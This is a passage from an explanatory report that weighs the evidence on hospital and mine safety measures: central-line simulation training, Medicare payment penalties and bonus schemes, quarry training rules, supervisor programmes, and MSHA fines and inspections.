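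In a study published in 2009, Barsuk's team then looked at infections after 92 junior doctors completed the simulator course in central-line insertion. In the intensive-care unit where they worked, infections from lines that junior doctors had inserted fell from 3.20 to 0.50 per 1,000 catheter-days, a reduction of 84%. A second unit in the same hospital averaged 5.03 over the whole period, but a difference-in-differences comparison would need to show whether that unit was also improving, and a single average does not. One unit also has few infections, so chance could account for part of the change.

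*The effects of graduate competency-based education and mastery learning on patient care*, a review of training in anaesthetic procedures, lists three studies that estimated the savings from such courses. One estimated that a four-hour course taken by 69 trainees saved about $700,000 a year. Another estimated $540,000, though that hospital also introduced other measures. The third gave a range from $63,000 to $800,000. All three compared trained doctors with their predecessors, so any decline in infections already under way would be counted as an effect of the course. The review also includes a randomised trial in which simulator-trained doctors more often succeeded at the first attempt. The trial is better evidence that the training improves skill, but it does not show that the training prevents infections.

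Hospitals often combine simulation with other measures. *Sustained reduction of catheter-associated bloodstream infections by simulator-training and self-assessment* (Zingg, Cartier and colleagues, 2011) describes a Geneva programme with seven components, including simulation, a checklist, a ready-made insertion set and a cart. Training doctors to insert lines does not stop germs from entering afterwards. *Hospital-Wide Multidisciplinary, Multimodal Intervention Programme to Reduce Central Venous Catheter-Associated Bloodstream Infection* (Zingg, Cartier and colleagues, 2014) evaluates a later programme at the same hospital, which trained 146 physicians on simulators and taught 1,274 nurses to care for the lines.

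### Medicare's refusal to pay

Medicare pays hospitals a set amount for each admission, based on the patient's diagnoses. A serious complication can move the patient into a higher-paying category, so before October 2008 a hospital could earn more if it caused an infection. Medicare then stopped the extra payment for several complications it considered preventable, including central-line infections and urinary infections from catheters.

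The main evaluation of the payment rule was an interrupted time series covering 398 hospitals or hospital systems from January 2006 to March 2011. It compared the two infections the rule targeted, central-line and urinary, with pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the rule did not cover. Rates of all three had been falling long before the rule took effect. After adjustment for those earlier trends, the ratio of the rate after the rule to the rate before it was 1.00 for central-line infections, or no change. The ratio was 1.03 for urinary infections and 0.99 for pneumonia, and neither differed significantly from 1.

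The researchers also looked for effects in particular kinds of hospital. Hospitals with the largest share of Medicare patients had the most to lose, but they responded no differently from the rest. The result also didn't depend on whether the state already required hospitals to report infections.

The small size of the penalty may explain this. Intensive-care patients usually have several serious diagnoses, and any one of them can keep the payment in the higher category. When one did, the hospital lost nothing if Medicare ignored the infection. The rule also left hospitals to find their own remedy, and by 2008 many were already adopting the five practices. The study is good evidence that this small penalty did not speed up progress, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the larger sums that later Medicare schemes put at stake.

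### Comparing the results

| Measure | Change in infection rate | Evidence | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone | 66% lower after 16–18 months | Before-and-after study of 103 units, with some support from later controlled studies | Staff time, supplies and a federal grant |
| Matching Michigan | 60% lower, but waiting units improved just as fast | Staggered start in four waves | Staff time and two training days for each wave |
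| Simulation training | 84% lower | One unit before and after, with a second unit as a rough comparison | Simulators and a few hours for each doctor |
| Medicare nonpayment | No change beyond the existing trend | Interrupted time series in 398 hospitals or systems, with an untargeted infection as a comparison | Little for Medicare |

The studies with the weakest designs reported the largest effects. The Chicago and Michigan studies could not separate the effect of their measures from a general decline in infections, whereas the English and Medicare studies could and found no effect beyond that decline. Even so, the randomised trial of the Keystone programme is a good reason to think the programme can prevent infections where practice is still poor. No comparable trial has measured the effect of simulation training on infections.

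Both programmes could pay for themselves even if only part of the reported reduction were real. Before Keystone, the participating units had 695 central-line infections a year, each estimated to cost between about $12,000 and $54,000. Preventing two-thirds of them would save roughly $5 million to $25 million a year across 67 hospitals. Medicare's rule cost little to run, but it was still a poor measure if it prevented no infections.

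Unlike deaths, recorded line infections can fall without patients becoming safer. In England, units sent between about 5 and 40 blood samples for testing per 100 patient-days, and a unit that tests less will find fewer infections. Units reported line infections in 17 of 177 patients with bacteria in their blood, but outside reviewers who checked the cases counted 21. Undercounting matters less to a before-and-after comparison if it stays constant, but closer scrutiny from managers could increase it. Keystone asked infection-control staff independent of the intensive-care unit to count infections, while the English programme let each unit choose who counted.

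Keystone's count also left out central lines inserted through a vein in the arm. A unit could therefore have lowered its rate by switching patients to those lines. Catheter-days hardly changed during the study, so units probably did not do this on a large scale.

Medicare applied its rule using hospital bills, which are easier to change than laboratory results. A hospital could avoid the penalty by leaving the infection off the bill or recording that the patient already had it on arrival. The evaluation avoided this problem by using the infection reports that hospitals send to the CDC. A study based on bills might have found a fall in billed infections even if the actual number had not changed.

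A count can also be accurate but miss infections outside intensive care. A Spanish programme similar to Keystone's halved the risk of infection in 192 intensive-care units within 18 months, according to *Trends in the epidemiology of catheter-related bloodstream infections*. Between 2007 and 2019, however, infections from lines inserted through smaller veins rose on ordinary wards in one Spanish region, while infections fell in its intensive-care units. Infections may have risen on the wards simply because doctors used such lines more often.

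### Infections during and after the pandemic

Central-line infections in American hospitals were still falling just before the COVID-19 pandemic, with a 7% drop from 2018 to 2019 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospitals saw drop in some HAIs last year*). Hospital infections then rose significantly during the pandemic (Health Policy Institute of Ohio, 2024). Most doctors who inserted lines in 2020 had also done so in 2019, so lost knowledge is an unlikely cause. Overcrowded units and sicker patients are more plausible causes, though the national figures do not separate their effects.

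The recovery began with a 9% fall in central-line infections from 2021 to 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HAIs decline significantly in acute care hospitals, CDC says*. CDC's *2024 National and State Healthcare-Associated Infections Progress Report* records another 9% fall from 2023 to 2024, including 10% in intensive care. The report compares the infections that hospitals reported with the number expected from 2015 rates, adjusted for factors such as hospital size and ward type. By that measure, 46 states and territories did better than the 2015 baseline in 2024, and one did worse.

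The fall in central-line infections cannot be credited to any single measure. Hospitals have trained staff and used checklists, and since 2011 they have also had to report these infections to receive their full annual increase in Medicare payments, as *Prevention of Device-Related Healthcare-Associated Infections* explains. Reporting also varies by state. The CDC cautions that states that audit hospital records are more likely to find infections, so a low rate may mean that a state's hospitals are safer or that the state checks them less closely.

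## Hospital bonuses and penalties for safety results

Medicare's refusal to pay for infections put little money at risk, but other schemes have put more at risk. Two of them had nearly the same rules but different early results. Bonuses in the American Premier demonstration had no detectable effect on deaths. Under the scheme in north-west England, deaths at first fell faster than in the rest of the country, but that advantage disappeared within about three years.

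### How much a hospital can gain or lose

Some schemes base payments on *process measures*, which record whether staff followed good practice, such as giving a pneumonia patient antibiotics within six hours of arrival. Others base them on outcomes, such as infections and deaths. Staff have more control over processes, since outcomes also depend on luck and on how ill the patients were.

The size of a bonus or penalty depends on which payments the percentage applies to. Suppose a hospital receives $100 million a year from Medicare, including $5 million for patients with heart failure. A 2% bonus on its heart-failure payments is worth $100,000, but a 1% penalty on all its Medicare payments costs $1 million.

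| Scheme | Start | Who gains or loses | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier demonstration, US | 2003 | Top fifth of volunteers gain | 1–2% of Medicare payments for that condition |
| Advancing Quality, England | 2008 | Top half gain in the first year | 2–4% of payments for that condition |
| Readmissions penalty, US | 2012 | Hospitals with more readmissions than expected lose | Up to 3% of Medicare payments |
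| Value-based purchasing, US | 2012 | Medicare withholds money and returns it according to performance | 2% of Medicare inpatient payments |
| Hospital-acquired condition penalty, US | 2014 | Worst quarter lose | 1% of Medicare payments |

Medicare's three national programmes produced $956 million in penalties in 2019, according to Waters and colleagues (2022).

### The Premier demonstration

Premier, a company owned by American hospitals, ran its scheme with Medicare from 2003 to 2009. About 250 hospitals volunteered, and Medicare scored them on more than 30 measures, mostly of process, for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacement.

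The bonuses and penalties were small. *Evaluation of the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration* (2009), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, reports $24.6 million in bonuses over the first three years. In the third year, 112 hospitals shared $7 million, an average of about $63,000 each. Hospitals could also lose money that year if they scored below the first-year cutoff for the bottom fifth. Nearly all of them had risen above it by then, and nine hospitals lost a total of $104,000.

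Scores rose quickly. The heart failure average went from 64.5% to 88.7% in three years, according to CMS's *Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration* (2008). Ashish Jha of the Harvard School of Public Health and his colleagues then checked whether fewer patients died. They used records of more than 6 million patients to compare 252 Premier hospitals with 3,363 others that published their quality results but received no bonuses. *Testing the Incentive Power of Pay for Performance* (Irshad, Janko and Koshy, 2013) reports that about 12% of patients in both groups died within 30 days at the start, and that the rate fell by about 0.04 percentage points a quarter in both. Hospitals that began with poor results, which had the most room to improve, did no better with bonuses than without them.

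The hospitals had volunteered, and 90% of them were private non-profits, compared with 61% of the comparison group. If they had already made the easiest improvements before 2003, the study would understate what bonuses can do elsewhere. In Harvard School of Public Health's *With Pay-for-Performance Expanding Across U.S. Under Affordable Care Act* (2012), Jha's team offered a different explanation, that the bonuses were small and mostly rewarded something other than survival. But deaths did not fall faster than in the comparison group even for heart attack and bypass surgery, where survival counted towards the bonus.

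### Advancing Quality in north-west England

All 24 eligible hospitals in north-west England joined Advancing Quality in October 2008. Premier helped to design the programme, which used similar measures. In the first year, the top 25% of hospitals for each condition received a 4% bonus on their payments for that condition, and the next 25% received 2%.

*Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues, 2012) compared deaths among patients admitted with pneumonia, heart failure or heart attack in the 18 months before and after the scheme began. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell from 21.9% to 20.1% in the north-west and from 20.2% to 19.3% elsewhere, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a reduction of 0.9 percentage points. The researchers also compared these conditions with six that earned no bonus, in case the region's hospitals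 were improving or worsening for some other reason. This raised the estimated reduction to 1.3 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 2.1), or about 890 fewer deaths.

The estimate rose because deaths from the six unrewarded conditions had fallen about 0.4 points less in the north-west than elsewhere. That gap could be chance, but if hospitals had moved staff and attention away from those patients to earn the bonus, the calculation would count the resulting harm as a benefit of the scheme. The simpler estimate of 0.9 points implies about 600 fewer deaths. A re-analysis by Kreif and colleagues, *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies*, compared the region with a weighted mix of other hospitals chosen to match its earlier death rates. The estimated reduction shrank to 0.45 points and was no longer statistically significant, though the method can mislead when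 there are few earlier periods to match.

Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*, tested whether unrewarded patients fared worse, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict. They linked 3.7 million emergency patients with 50 unrewarded conditions to the doctors responsible for them. Where neither the doctor nor close colleagues treated any rewarded patients, the death rate rose by 0.32 percentage points relative to other regions. But each rewarded patient a doctor treated per quarter was associated with a death rate 0.008 points lower among that doctor's other patients, perhaps because the doctor applied what they had learned from the scheme. A doctor would need to treat about 40 rewarded patients a quarter to offset the increase, and the average in the north-west was 33. Overall, deaths among unrewarded patients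 rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance.

The gain for patients with the conditions covered by the bonuses did not last. *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England* (Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues, 2014) followed the hospitals for 42 months. Mortality kept falling in the north-west but fell faster elsewhere. By the end, the estimated reduction in the north-west relative to elsewhere was 0.1 percentage points (confidence interval from a 0.6-point reduction to a 0.3-point increase).

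### Why similar bonuses gave different results

Advancing Quality offered larger percentage bonuses than Premier and paid a larger share of its hospitals. In its first year it distributed £3.2 million among 24 hospitals, an average of about £130,000 each. This was several times Premier's average but still small for a large hospital, so the size of the bonuses alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

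Hospital executives in England also agreed to pass bonuses to the clinical teams that had earned them, which should motivate staff more than a payment into general funds. But *A qualitative and quantitative evaluation of the Advancing Quality pay-for-performance programme* (McDonald, Boaden and colleagues, 2015) found that hospitals often spent money on nurses and record-keeping staff wherever scores were poor, and the link between a team's results and its reward became unclear.

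The two evaluations also measured different things. Premier's comparison hospitals already published their quality results, so Jha's team estimated the effect of adding bonuses to publicity. Hospitals outside north-west England had no league table for these measures, so Sutton and colleagues estimated the combined effect of the bonuses, the publicity and everything else the scheme paid for. Bonuses were only £5 million of the £13 million spent in the first 18 months, and running the scheme cost another £7 million.

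Some of the remaining money paid for full-day events for staff from all the hospitals, where each team put up a display and described its failures as well as its successes. The organisers also built a website for sharing advice, but almost nobody had time to use it. Hospitals helped one another even though they were competing for the bonus, and managers worried about the league table even when little money depended on it. This resembles the community that Dixon-Woods credited for much of Keystone's success, although Premier had also run joint learning events in the US.

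McDonald and colleagues also found that process scores were too weakly linked to survival for their improvement to plausibly explain the fall in deaths. If the early gain was real, much of it probably came from changes the scores did not capture, such as hiring specialist nurses to follow patients from ward to ward. These changes were fragile because they depended on a few people reminding their colleagues, and many staff did not know the scheme existed.

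The north-west's advantage faded after April 2010, when the region replaced bonuses with money that hospitals lost if they missed a target. The switch may explain the change, although process scores kept rising afterwards. Two other English regions had also adopted similar payments. Deaths fell faster there than in the remaining regions, though the difference was significant only for heart attack. If the rest of England was copying the north-west, the comparison would understate the scheme's lasting benefit. The first improvements may also have been the easiest to make. The data do not separate these explanations, and the scheme's long-term effect on deaths remains unproven.

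### Penalising the worst quarter

The Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program penalises hospitals for harm instead of rewarding good practice. Medicare averages six scores for each hospital. Five cover infections, including those from central lines and urinary catheters, and the sixth combines other complications recorded in hospital bills. Holmes, Boston and Taylor (2026), in *Validation of an Internal Infection Control Chatbot*, counted 3,082 hospitals in the 2025 data. The worst quarter, about 770 hospitals, loses 1% of its Medicare payments.

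Because the cut-off is a rank, a quarter of hospitals lose money even if every hospital improves. This keeps pressure on hospitals to improve, which Premier's fixed threshold failed to do, but a hospital cannot know what score will avoid the penalty. Medicare has also tended to announce scoring changes after the period they apply to has ended.

Researchers can test the penalty by comparing hospitals on either side of the cut-off. A hospital just inside the worst quarter is almost the same as one just outside it, and both are equally likely to have had a run of bad luck. If the penalty works, the penalised hospital should improve more over the next year or two. This comparison, called a *regression discontinuity*, avoids the bias from regression to the mean, which would make the penalty look more effective than it is in a simple before-and-after study of penalised hospitals.

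Sankaran, Sukul and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in hospital safety following penalties*, compared hospitals on either side of the penalty cutoff, using data from the first year of penalties and 15 million hospital stays. They found no significant change in the targeted complications, readmissions or deaths. This comparison measures the effect of receiving a penalty, but it can't show whether the threat of one improved hospitals on both sides of the cutoff.

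*Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program is not associated with additional patient safety improvement* (Sheetz and colleagues) used a Michigan surgical register covering 2010 to 2018 and found no improvement beyond existing trends. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) compared infections after two targeted operations with infections after operations the penalty did not cover, and found no significant effect. Its data stop in September 2015, a year after penalties began. *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* (Waters and colleagues) examined all three Medicare programmes together in 14 states and found no consistent improvement in the results they targeted.

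### Hospitals that look harder for harm

A hospital can record more complications because it harms more patients or because it tests more of them. The second possibility is called *surveillance bias*. Suppose two hospitals each have 30 patients with catheter infections. One tests every patient with a fever and finds 27 of the infections, while the other tests less often and finds 15. The first would look nearly twice as dangerous and might lose 1% of its Medicare income. It could improve its score by testing less, but some infected patients would then go untreated. Testing rates varied eightfold among English intensive-care units.

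Critics suspect that the penalty falls so often on teaching hospitals partly because they have more specialists and equipment for finding complications. *Teaching and Safety-Net Hospital Penalization in the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program* found that major teaching hospitals that also serve many poor patients were about twice as likely as others to be penalised. Sicker patients or worse care could also explain this, and Medicare adjusts only partly for differences between hospitals. A University of Michigan (2020) policy brief judged the measures too unreliable to support penalties.

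Death rates are a weak check on whether penalised hospitals were less safe or just more thorough in looking for complications. Rapaport, a journalist who reported on Sankaran's study, gives 2.72 complications per 1,000 patients in penalised hospitals and 2.06 in the others, with deaths at about 9% in both. Equal death rates are consistent with greater thoroughness, but a gap of less than one complication per 1,000 patients would barely change a death rate of 90 per 1,000, even if it reflected a real difference in safety. Comparing how often hospitals test similar patients would be a better check.

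The penalty also covers only a small part of the harm hospitals do. *Changes in Hospital Acquired Conditions and Mortality* (Arntson, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) cites a broader national figure of 121 hospital-acquired conditions per 1,000 discharges, more than 40 times the rate in Sankaran's data.

### Did the readmissions penalty raise deaths?

Medicare's readmissions penalty cuts hospitals' payments by up to 3% if too many patients return within 30 days. *Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals* found that readmissions after heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia fell at least as much in hospitals serving many poor patients as elsewhere. Medicare still penalised those hospitals more often in every year from 2013 to 2016. Part of the overall fall in readmissions was an artefact of regression to the mean, which Hoffman and Yakusheva measured, and of a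 change in claim forms that let hospitals list more diagnoses. The extra diagnoses made patients look sicker, which lowered adjusted readmission rates.

A readmission can result from poor care, but it can also save a patient's life. A hospital can avoid one by treating a returning patient in the emergency department and sending them home, and a patient who dies at home doesn't count as a readmission. Deaths do count in value-based purchasing, but only as one of several measures that determine how Medicare distributes the 2% of payments it withholds.

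In 2018 two research teams reached different conclusions from Medicare records. Wadhera and colleagues, in *JAMA*, found that deaths in the month after discharge rose faster for heart-failure and pneumonia patients after the government announced the penalty. For heart failure the extra rise was roughly a quarter of a percentage point. It was concentrated among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed to be readmitted. Khera and colleagues, in *JAMA Network Open*, found that these deaths were already rising before the announcement, and that the trend did not change when the penalty was announced or when it began.

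The dispute is mostly about the earlier trend, because nearly every hospital faced the penalty at once and neither team had an unaffected comparison group. Hospitals may also have been sending more dying patients home or to hospices, which would shift deaths from the hospital's count to the month after discharge. The evidence does not establish that the penalty caused deaths, but it does not rule out a small increase among heart-failure patients. Heart failure is so common that an increase of even a quarter of a percentage point would mean many deaths.

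### The American programmes in 2026

Premier's scheme ended in 2009 and became the model for value-based purchasing. Medicare has kept all three national programmes for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. Hospitals with the worst complication scores can still lose 1% of their payments (Virginia Department of Health, *CMS Fiscal Year 2027 Acute Care Hospital and Long-Term Care Hospital*, 2026). The new rules add no measures to that penalty or to value-based purchasing (McDermott+, *CMS releases FY 2027 IPPS final rule*), but they extend the readmissions penalty to patients treated for sepsis (ACDIS, *FY 2027 IPPS final rule released, increasing Medicare rates by 2.3%*).

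## Training miners and training their supervisors

The hospital payment schemes put money at stake and mostly let managers decide how to reduce harm. In 1999, US mine regulators instead made safety training compulsory at about 10,000 quarries and gravel pits. Most kinds of injury then fell no faster than before. In two earlier projects that worked with supervisors and managers, lost-time injuries reportedly fell by nearly half, but each project took place at a single mine.

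### Compulsory training at quarries and gravel pits

In 1979 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which inspects American mines, issued rules requiring mines to train their workers. Owners of quarries and gravel pits complained that officials had written the rules with coal mines in mind. From 1980, Congress barred MSHA from spending money to enforce the rules at such sites, which make up nearly three-quarters of American mines. The ban lasted about two decades. *Evaluation of the Impact of a Mandatory Safety Training Regulation* (Monforton, 2009) traces its end to a run of deaths and a front-page story in *USA Today*. From 1993 to 1997, the exempt mines accounted for 64% of the hours worked at surface mines but 163 of the 200 deaths.

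The new rule, Part 46, took effect in October 2000. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, publishes the current text as *Training and Retraining of Miners Engaged in Shell Dredging* (1999). New miners must receive at least 24 hours of training, including four before they start work. Those four hours include a tour of the mine and cover emergency procedures, miners' legal rights, how to report a hazard, and hazards such as electricity, vehicles and unstable ground. Until they finish the 24 hours, new miners must work where an experienced miner can watch them. Every miner also gets eight hours of refresher training a year, and instruction before taking on an unfamiliar task. Each mine must have a written training plan and keep signed records.

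MSHA predicted in its *Final Regulatory Economic Analysis and Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999) that the rule would prevent about 10 deaths and 557 injuries a year and cost about $18 million a year.

### Injuries before and after the rule

Monforton and Windsor (2010), in *An impact evaluation of a federal mine safety training regulation*, tested the rule's effect on injuries with an interrupted time series, using quarterly injury counts and working hours from 7,998 covered mines from 1995 to 2006. Injuries that needed only medical treatment, restricted-duty injuries and lost-time injuries all became less common, but each decline continued the earlier trend, with no sign that the rule had added to it.

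According to Monforton, the death rate was 33% lower after the rule than before it, falling from 0.025 to 0.017 per 200,000 hours, but she judged the fall consistent with the existing trend and found little evidence that the rule had contributed. Her data contained 259 deaths over 48 quarters, or about five a quarter, so she could have missed a modest benefit. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made MSHA's forecast look accurate, since the 10 fewer deaths a year it predicted would have been a cut of about 30% from the mid-1990s average.

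Permanently disabling injuries, such as the loss of an eye or a limb, were the exception. Their rate was 41% lower after the rule took effect (rate ratio 0.591, confidence interval 0.529 to 0.661). Monforton and Windsor thought it plausible that the rule had caused the drop, but they did not attribute the drop to it because no other type of injury showed the same effect. HealthDay's *Safety Training Makes for Safer Mining* (2010) nevertheless reported that the policy had reduced disabling injuries.

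### Why the rule may have changed so little

Many mines were already training their workers. MSHA's *Training and Retraining of Miners Engaged in Shell Dredging* (1999), the notice that introduced the rule, estimates that 60% of exempt mines with five or fewer workers fell short of the older training standard, as did 40% of those with six to 19 workers and 20% of larger ones. Weighted by the number of miners in each group, these estimates imply that only about 31% of miners worked at mines that had to start or expand their training. If the new training cut injuries among those miners by a fifth, the rate for all miners would fall by about 6%. Researchers would struggle to detect that effect because the overall injury rate was 19% lower after the rule for reasons that mostly predated it.

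By the same arithmetic, the rule probably doesn't explain the whole 41% fall in disabling injuries. Even if training had prevented every disabling injury among the 31%, the total would have dropped by only about 31%. The rule could account for the whole fall only if the untrained mines had far more than their share of these injuries, or if it also improved training at mines that already met the standard. MSHA found that small mines had both the worst training records and the highest death rates, so the untrained mines may have had somewhat more than their share.

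Two arguments support a real effect on disabling injuries. Part 46 recommends refresher training on the equipment behind most deaths and serious injuries, such as haul trucks, conveyors and crushers. This training might prevent amputations but not back sprains. Training also teaches miners their rights and how to report hazards, so they could report more minor injuries, which would hide a real improvement. Amputations are hard to leave out of the records, with or without training. But these are guesses, and Monforton and Windsor had no data on what individual miners learned.

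MSHA published the rule a year before it took effect and encouraged mines to begin early, so some of the quarters that Monforton and Windsor counted as "before" probably included new training, which makes their comparison less clear. The study also had no group of mines outside the rule to show what would have happened without it.

The training itself may have been too weak. Part 46 requires a set number of hours, and a mine can count informal safety talks towards them if it documents each one. Mines must describe how they will evaluate their training, but the rule sets no passing score for miners. By contrast, the Chicago doctors who practised inserting central lines on a simulator had to pass a test to finish their training.

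### Supervisors in Wyoming, a whole company in Idaho

Between 1978 and 1982, a team led by Fred Fiedler, a psychologist at the University of Washington, tested two programmes meant to make mines safer through their managers. Their report, the Bureau of Mines' *The Effectiveness of Organization and Management Training on Safety and Productivity* (1983), compares each test mine with similar mines nearby. The team assigned the programmes according to each mine's distance from the consultants' offices.

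The Texasgulf mine in Wyoming produced trona, a mineral used in making glass, and had about 500 employees. The team gave the mine's managers and supervisors 26 hours of structured training and had almost no contact with ordinary miners. One part taught supervisors to recognise their own leadership style and adjust their working situation to suit it. In another, they watched short films of a foreman dealing with a problem, such as an angry worker or a recent accident, and then acted out similar scenes. The team also designed a form on which managers rated how often each supervisor corrected hazards immediately and kept the pace of work consistent with safety.

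Fiedler's team used a more intensive method at the Lucky Friday silver mine in Idaho, which had about 270 miners and one of the worst safety records in the state. Consultants made 56 visits to its owner, the Hecla Mining Company. They held long meetings in which each boss and his immediate subordinates identified their main problems and agreed on solutions. The meetings started with the company president and ended with shift bosses and their crews. Hecla's Star mine, a few miles away, did not get the programme and served as the comparison.

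The Lucky Friday meetings led to changes in how the mine was run. Managers raised the mine's safety officer from shift boss to foreman rank, which gave him more authority over miners and bosses, and made the mine managers responsible for safety inspections. They began to monitor each shift boss's accident and production records publicly. They also introduced bonuses, including a $10,000 "pot of silver" that shrank with every reportable accident over six weeks. Workers who had no accidents shared what remained, about $25 each. The programme therefore combined measures focused on people, structure and incentives.

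| Lost-time injuries per 200,000 hours | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky Friday | 23.5 | 21.0 | 21.1 | 11.4 |
| Star | 11.1 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| Other mines in the district | 11.8 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Lucky Friday's injury rate fell by 46% in 1981, when the consultants did most of their work there. It fell by 9.7 injuries per 200,000 hours, compared with 1.2 at Star, so the difference-in-differences estimate is a reduction of 8.5. Regression to the mean is a weaker explanation here than usual, because Lucky Friday's rate had been high for three years in a row. At a mine of this size, the fall meant roughly 20 fewer injuries than expected that year, which is too many to attribute to chance.

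At the Texasgulf mine in Wyoming, the lost-time accident rate fell by 48% between 1978 and 1981, more than at the three other trona mines. But the mine had opened only in 1975, and new mines often become safer as they become established. Working days lost to injuries halved in 1979 and then rose again. Managers rated their supervisors' handling of safety at 4.15 out of 5 before the training and 4.22 afterwards, a small change in behaviour compared with the fall in accidents. But the share of underground production workers dissatisfied with the company's safety efforts fell from 42% to 18%.

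Federal citations for safety violations fell at both mines. Texasgulf's dropped to about a tenth of their 1978 level, but inspectors had been enforcing a new law aggressively that year, and the Bureau of Mines report warns against taking the fall at face value. Lucky Friday had previously received more citations than Star, but in 1981 it received 0.6 a month, leaving out the months of a strike, and Star received 1.67.

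Improving safety did not clearly reduce output, though the evidence that it raised output is weak. According to the report, Texasgulf's productivity rose by 1.7% on average during the project, but the annual figures show that its tons per hour fell by about 8% between 1978 and 1981, while the average for the other trona mines fell by about 12%. At Lucky Friday, output per shift fell by 6% in 1981, while productivity among Star's underground workers rose by about 20%.

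A nine-week strike at Lucky Friday in the spring of 1981 makes all of that mine's results harder to interpret. Injury rates account for the lost hours, but miners who had just gone two months without wages may have been reluctant to take time off after an injury. Total absence from work fell sharply after the strike, and Fiedler's team suspected that miners were making up lost pay. The bonuses gave them another reason not to report injuries.

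The team tested each method at only one mine, so something else about that mine could have produced the result. Fiedler and his colleague Martin Chemers, who ran the Wyoming programme, had helped to write the leadership course they were testing, although an engineer who had no part in designing the project analysed the data. The team concluded that both methods worked and that neither was clearly better. The Idaho programme cost about $200,000, considerably more than the one in Wyoming.

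### Twenty safety measures at four mining companies

Griffin, Bui and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Management Interventions to Reduce Injuries and Maximize Economic Benefits*, looked at a wider range of measures. They interviewed staff at one site in each of four US mining companies and listed 20 safety measures the sites had introduced. They then used a statistical method to search injury records from 1990 to 2013 for dates when the average rate shifted, and checked which measures had started around those dates.

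Six of the 20 measures coincided with a drop in all injuries. Four were behavioural:

- a training programme in which work crews took part in running safety;
- a five-point card that supervisors and miners used to check the workplace and the task;
- training in a short risk assessment before each job;
- a scheme in which miners watched one another work and gave immediate feedback.

The other two were new lifting equipment and regular updates to written procedures. A seventh measure, which combined risk-assessment training with safety observations, coincided with a drop only in lost-time injuries.

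The six measures correspond to only three drops in injuries, because some sites introduced several measures at about the same time. A cement plant introduced the procedures, the lifting equipment and the risk-assessment training shortly before its injury rate fell from 20.9 to 8.8 per 200,000 hours. The rate had been 9.9 in the 1990s and had doubled around 2000, so it may simply have returned to normal, as Griffin and colleagues acknowledge. Their study had no comparison mines, and some of the 20 measures introduced over two decades were likely to coincide with a drop by chance.

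Behavioural measures did not work everywhere. One coal mine spent $1 million on a programme to change managers' and hourly workers' attitudes to safety, and another $1 million on training to prevent sprains and falls. Neither coincided with a drop in the mine's injury rate, perhaps because the rate was already low. The successful behavioural measures were mostly routines that miners and supervisors followed during the working day. Under the five-point card, for example, supervisors checked on crews at work, so the card changed oversight as well as what miners knew.

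### Who could change the work

A foreman can slow a crew down, stop a machine or move someone out of a dangerous spot. In Wyoming, the supervisors who took the course already had this power, and their managers rated them on how they used it. In Idaho, the meetings included the people who could promote the safety officer. Part 46 mostly teaches miners to recognise and report hazards, and someone else usually decides whether to fix them. A gravel-pit worker who knows a conveyor needs a guard may be in the same position as the junior doctor in England who knew how to insert a line safely but could not overrule the consultant.

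This explanation has a weakness, because Part 46 also covers owners and supervisors who do mining work themselves. That is probably common at pits with five or fewer workers, so the people taking the course there often had the power to act on it. Monforton compared mines owned by the ten largest companies with all other mines and found no effect of the rule in either group.

The better results for supervisor training also come from weaker studies, and the mines that trained supervisors changed appraisals, responsibilities or bonuses at the same time. Strong studies of mine safety are scarce. The US Labor Department's evidence clearinghouse, CLEAR (2021), found 15 eligible studies published between 2008 and 2019 and rated nine as high or moderate causal evidence.

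A small randomised trial in India suggests that training workers can help even if their supervisors receive none. The review *In Search of Concrete Outcomes* reports that workers at three stone quarries had eleven sessions of teaching, group motivation and individual counselling, while workers at three others had a single lesson. Injuries fell by 12% from their earlier level, with a confidence interval from 3% to 21%. If Part 46 had had the same effect on the 31% of American miners whose training it changed, the injury rate for all miners would have fallen by less than 4%, probably too little for Monforton and Windsor to detect.

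## Inspections, fines and public disclosure in US mines

MSHA's training rule specified what mine owners had to teach but mostly left them to decide which hazards to fix. The agency's inspectors have more direct power because they can order repairs, fine owners and send workers out of dangerous areas. In 2007 MSHA raised its fines sharply and, six months later, began inspecting mines more often. Accidents fell after inspections increased but not detectably after fines rose. In 2010 Congress required publicly traded mining companies to include their safety records in their reports to investors.

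### How MSHA inspects and fines mines

The law requires MSHA to fully inspect every underground mine four times a year and every surface mine twice. Owners know how often inspectors should come, but inspectors vary the month and the route. In *Regulation Enforcement*, an economic study of this system, Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022) found that these regular visits made up about 46% of inspections from 2004 to 2009. The rest included checks on earlier repairs, investigations of accidents and complaints, and extra visits to very hazardous mines, such as those with a lot of explosive gas.

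An inspector who finds a violation issues a citation with a deadline for fixing it. More than half of the deadlines in those years were a day or less. If the owner misses the deadline without good reason, the inspector can issue a withdrawal order, which keeps workers away from the equipment or area until the owner fixes the problem.

MSHA sets the fine with a points formula. A mine gets points for its size, its recent violations, how negligent the owner was, how likely an injury was, how serious it could have been and how many workers it could have affected. A table converts the total into dollars, with 10% off for a prompt repair. Owners can ask for a lower fine if the full amount would threaten their business.

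Fines are an incentive measure. Inspections are a structural measure because they add outside oversight, but they also make fines more likely, so a study of either partly measures the effect of the other.

### Higher fines, then more inspections

In 2006, Congress ordered MSHA to revise its fines, and the new formula took effect on 23 April 2007. In an example the agency published, the average fine at one Peabody coal mine would have risen from $68 to $586. Owners had seen the proposal in September 2006, so they had time to prepare. The average mine's quarterly payments more than tripled, but accidents did not fall below their earlier trend.

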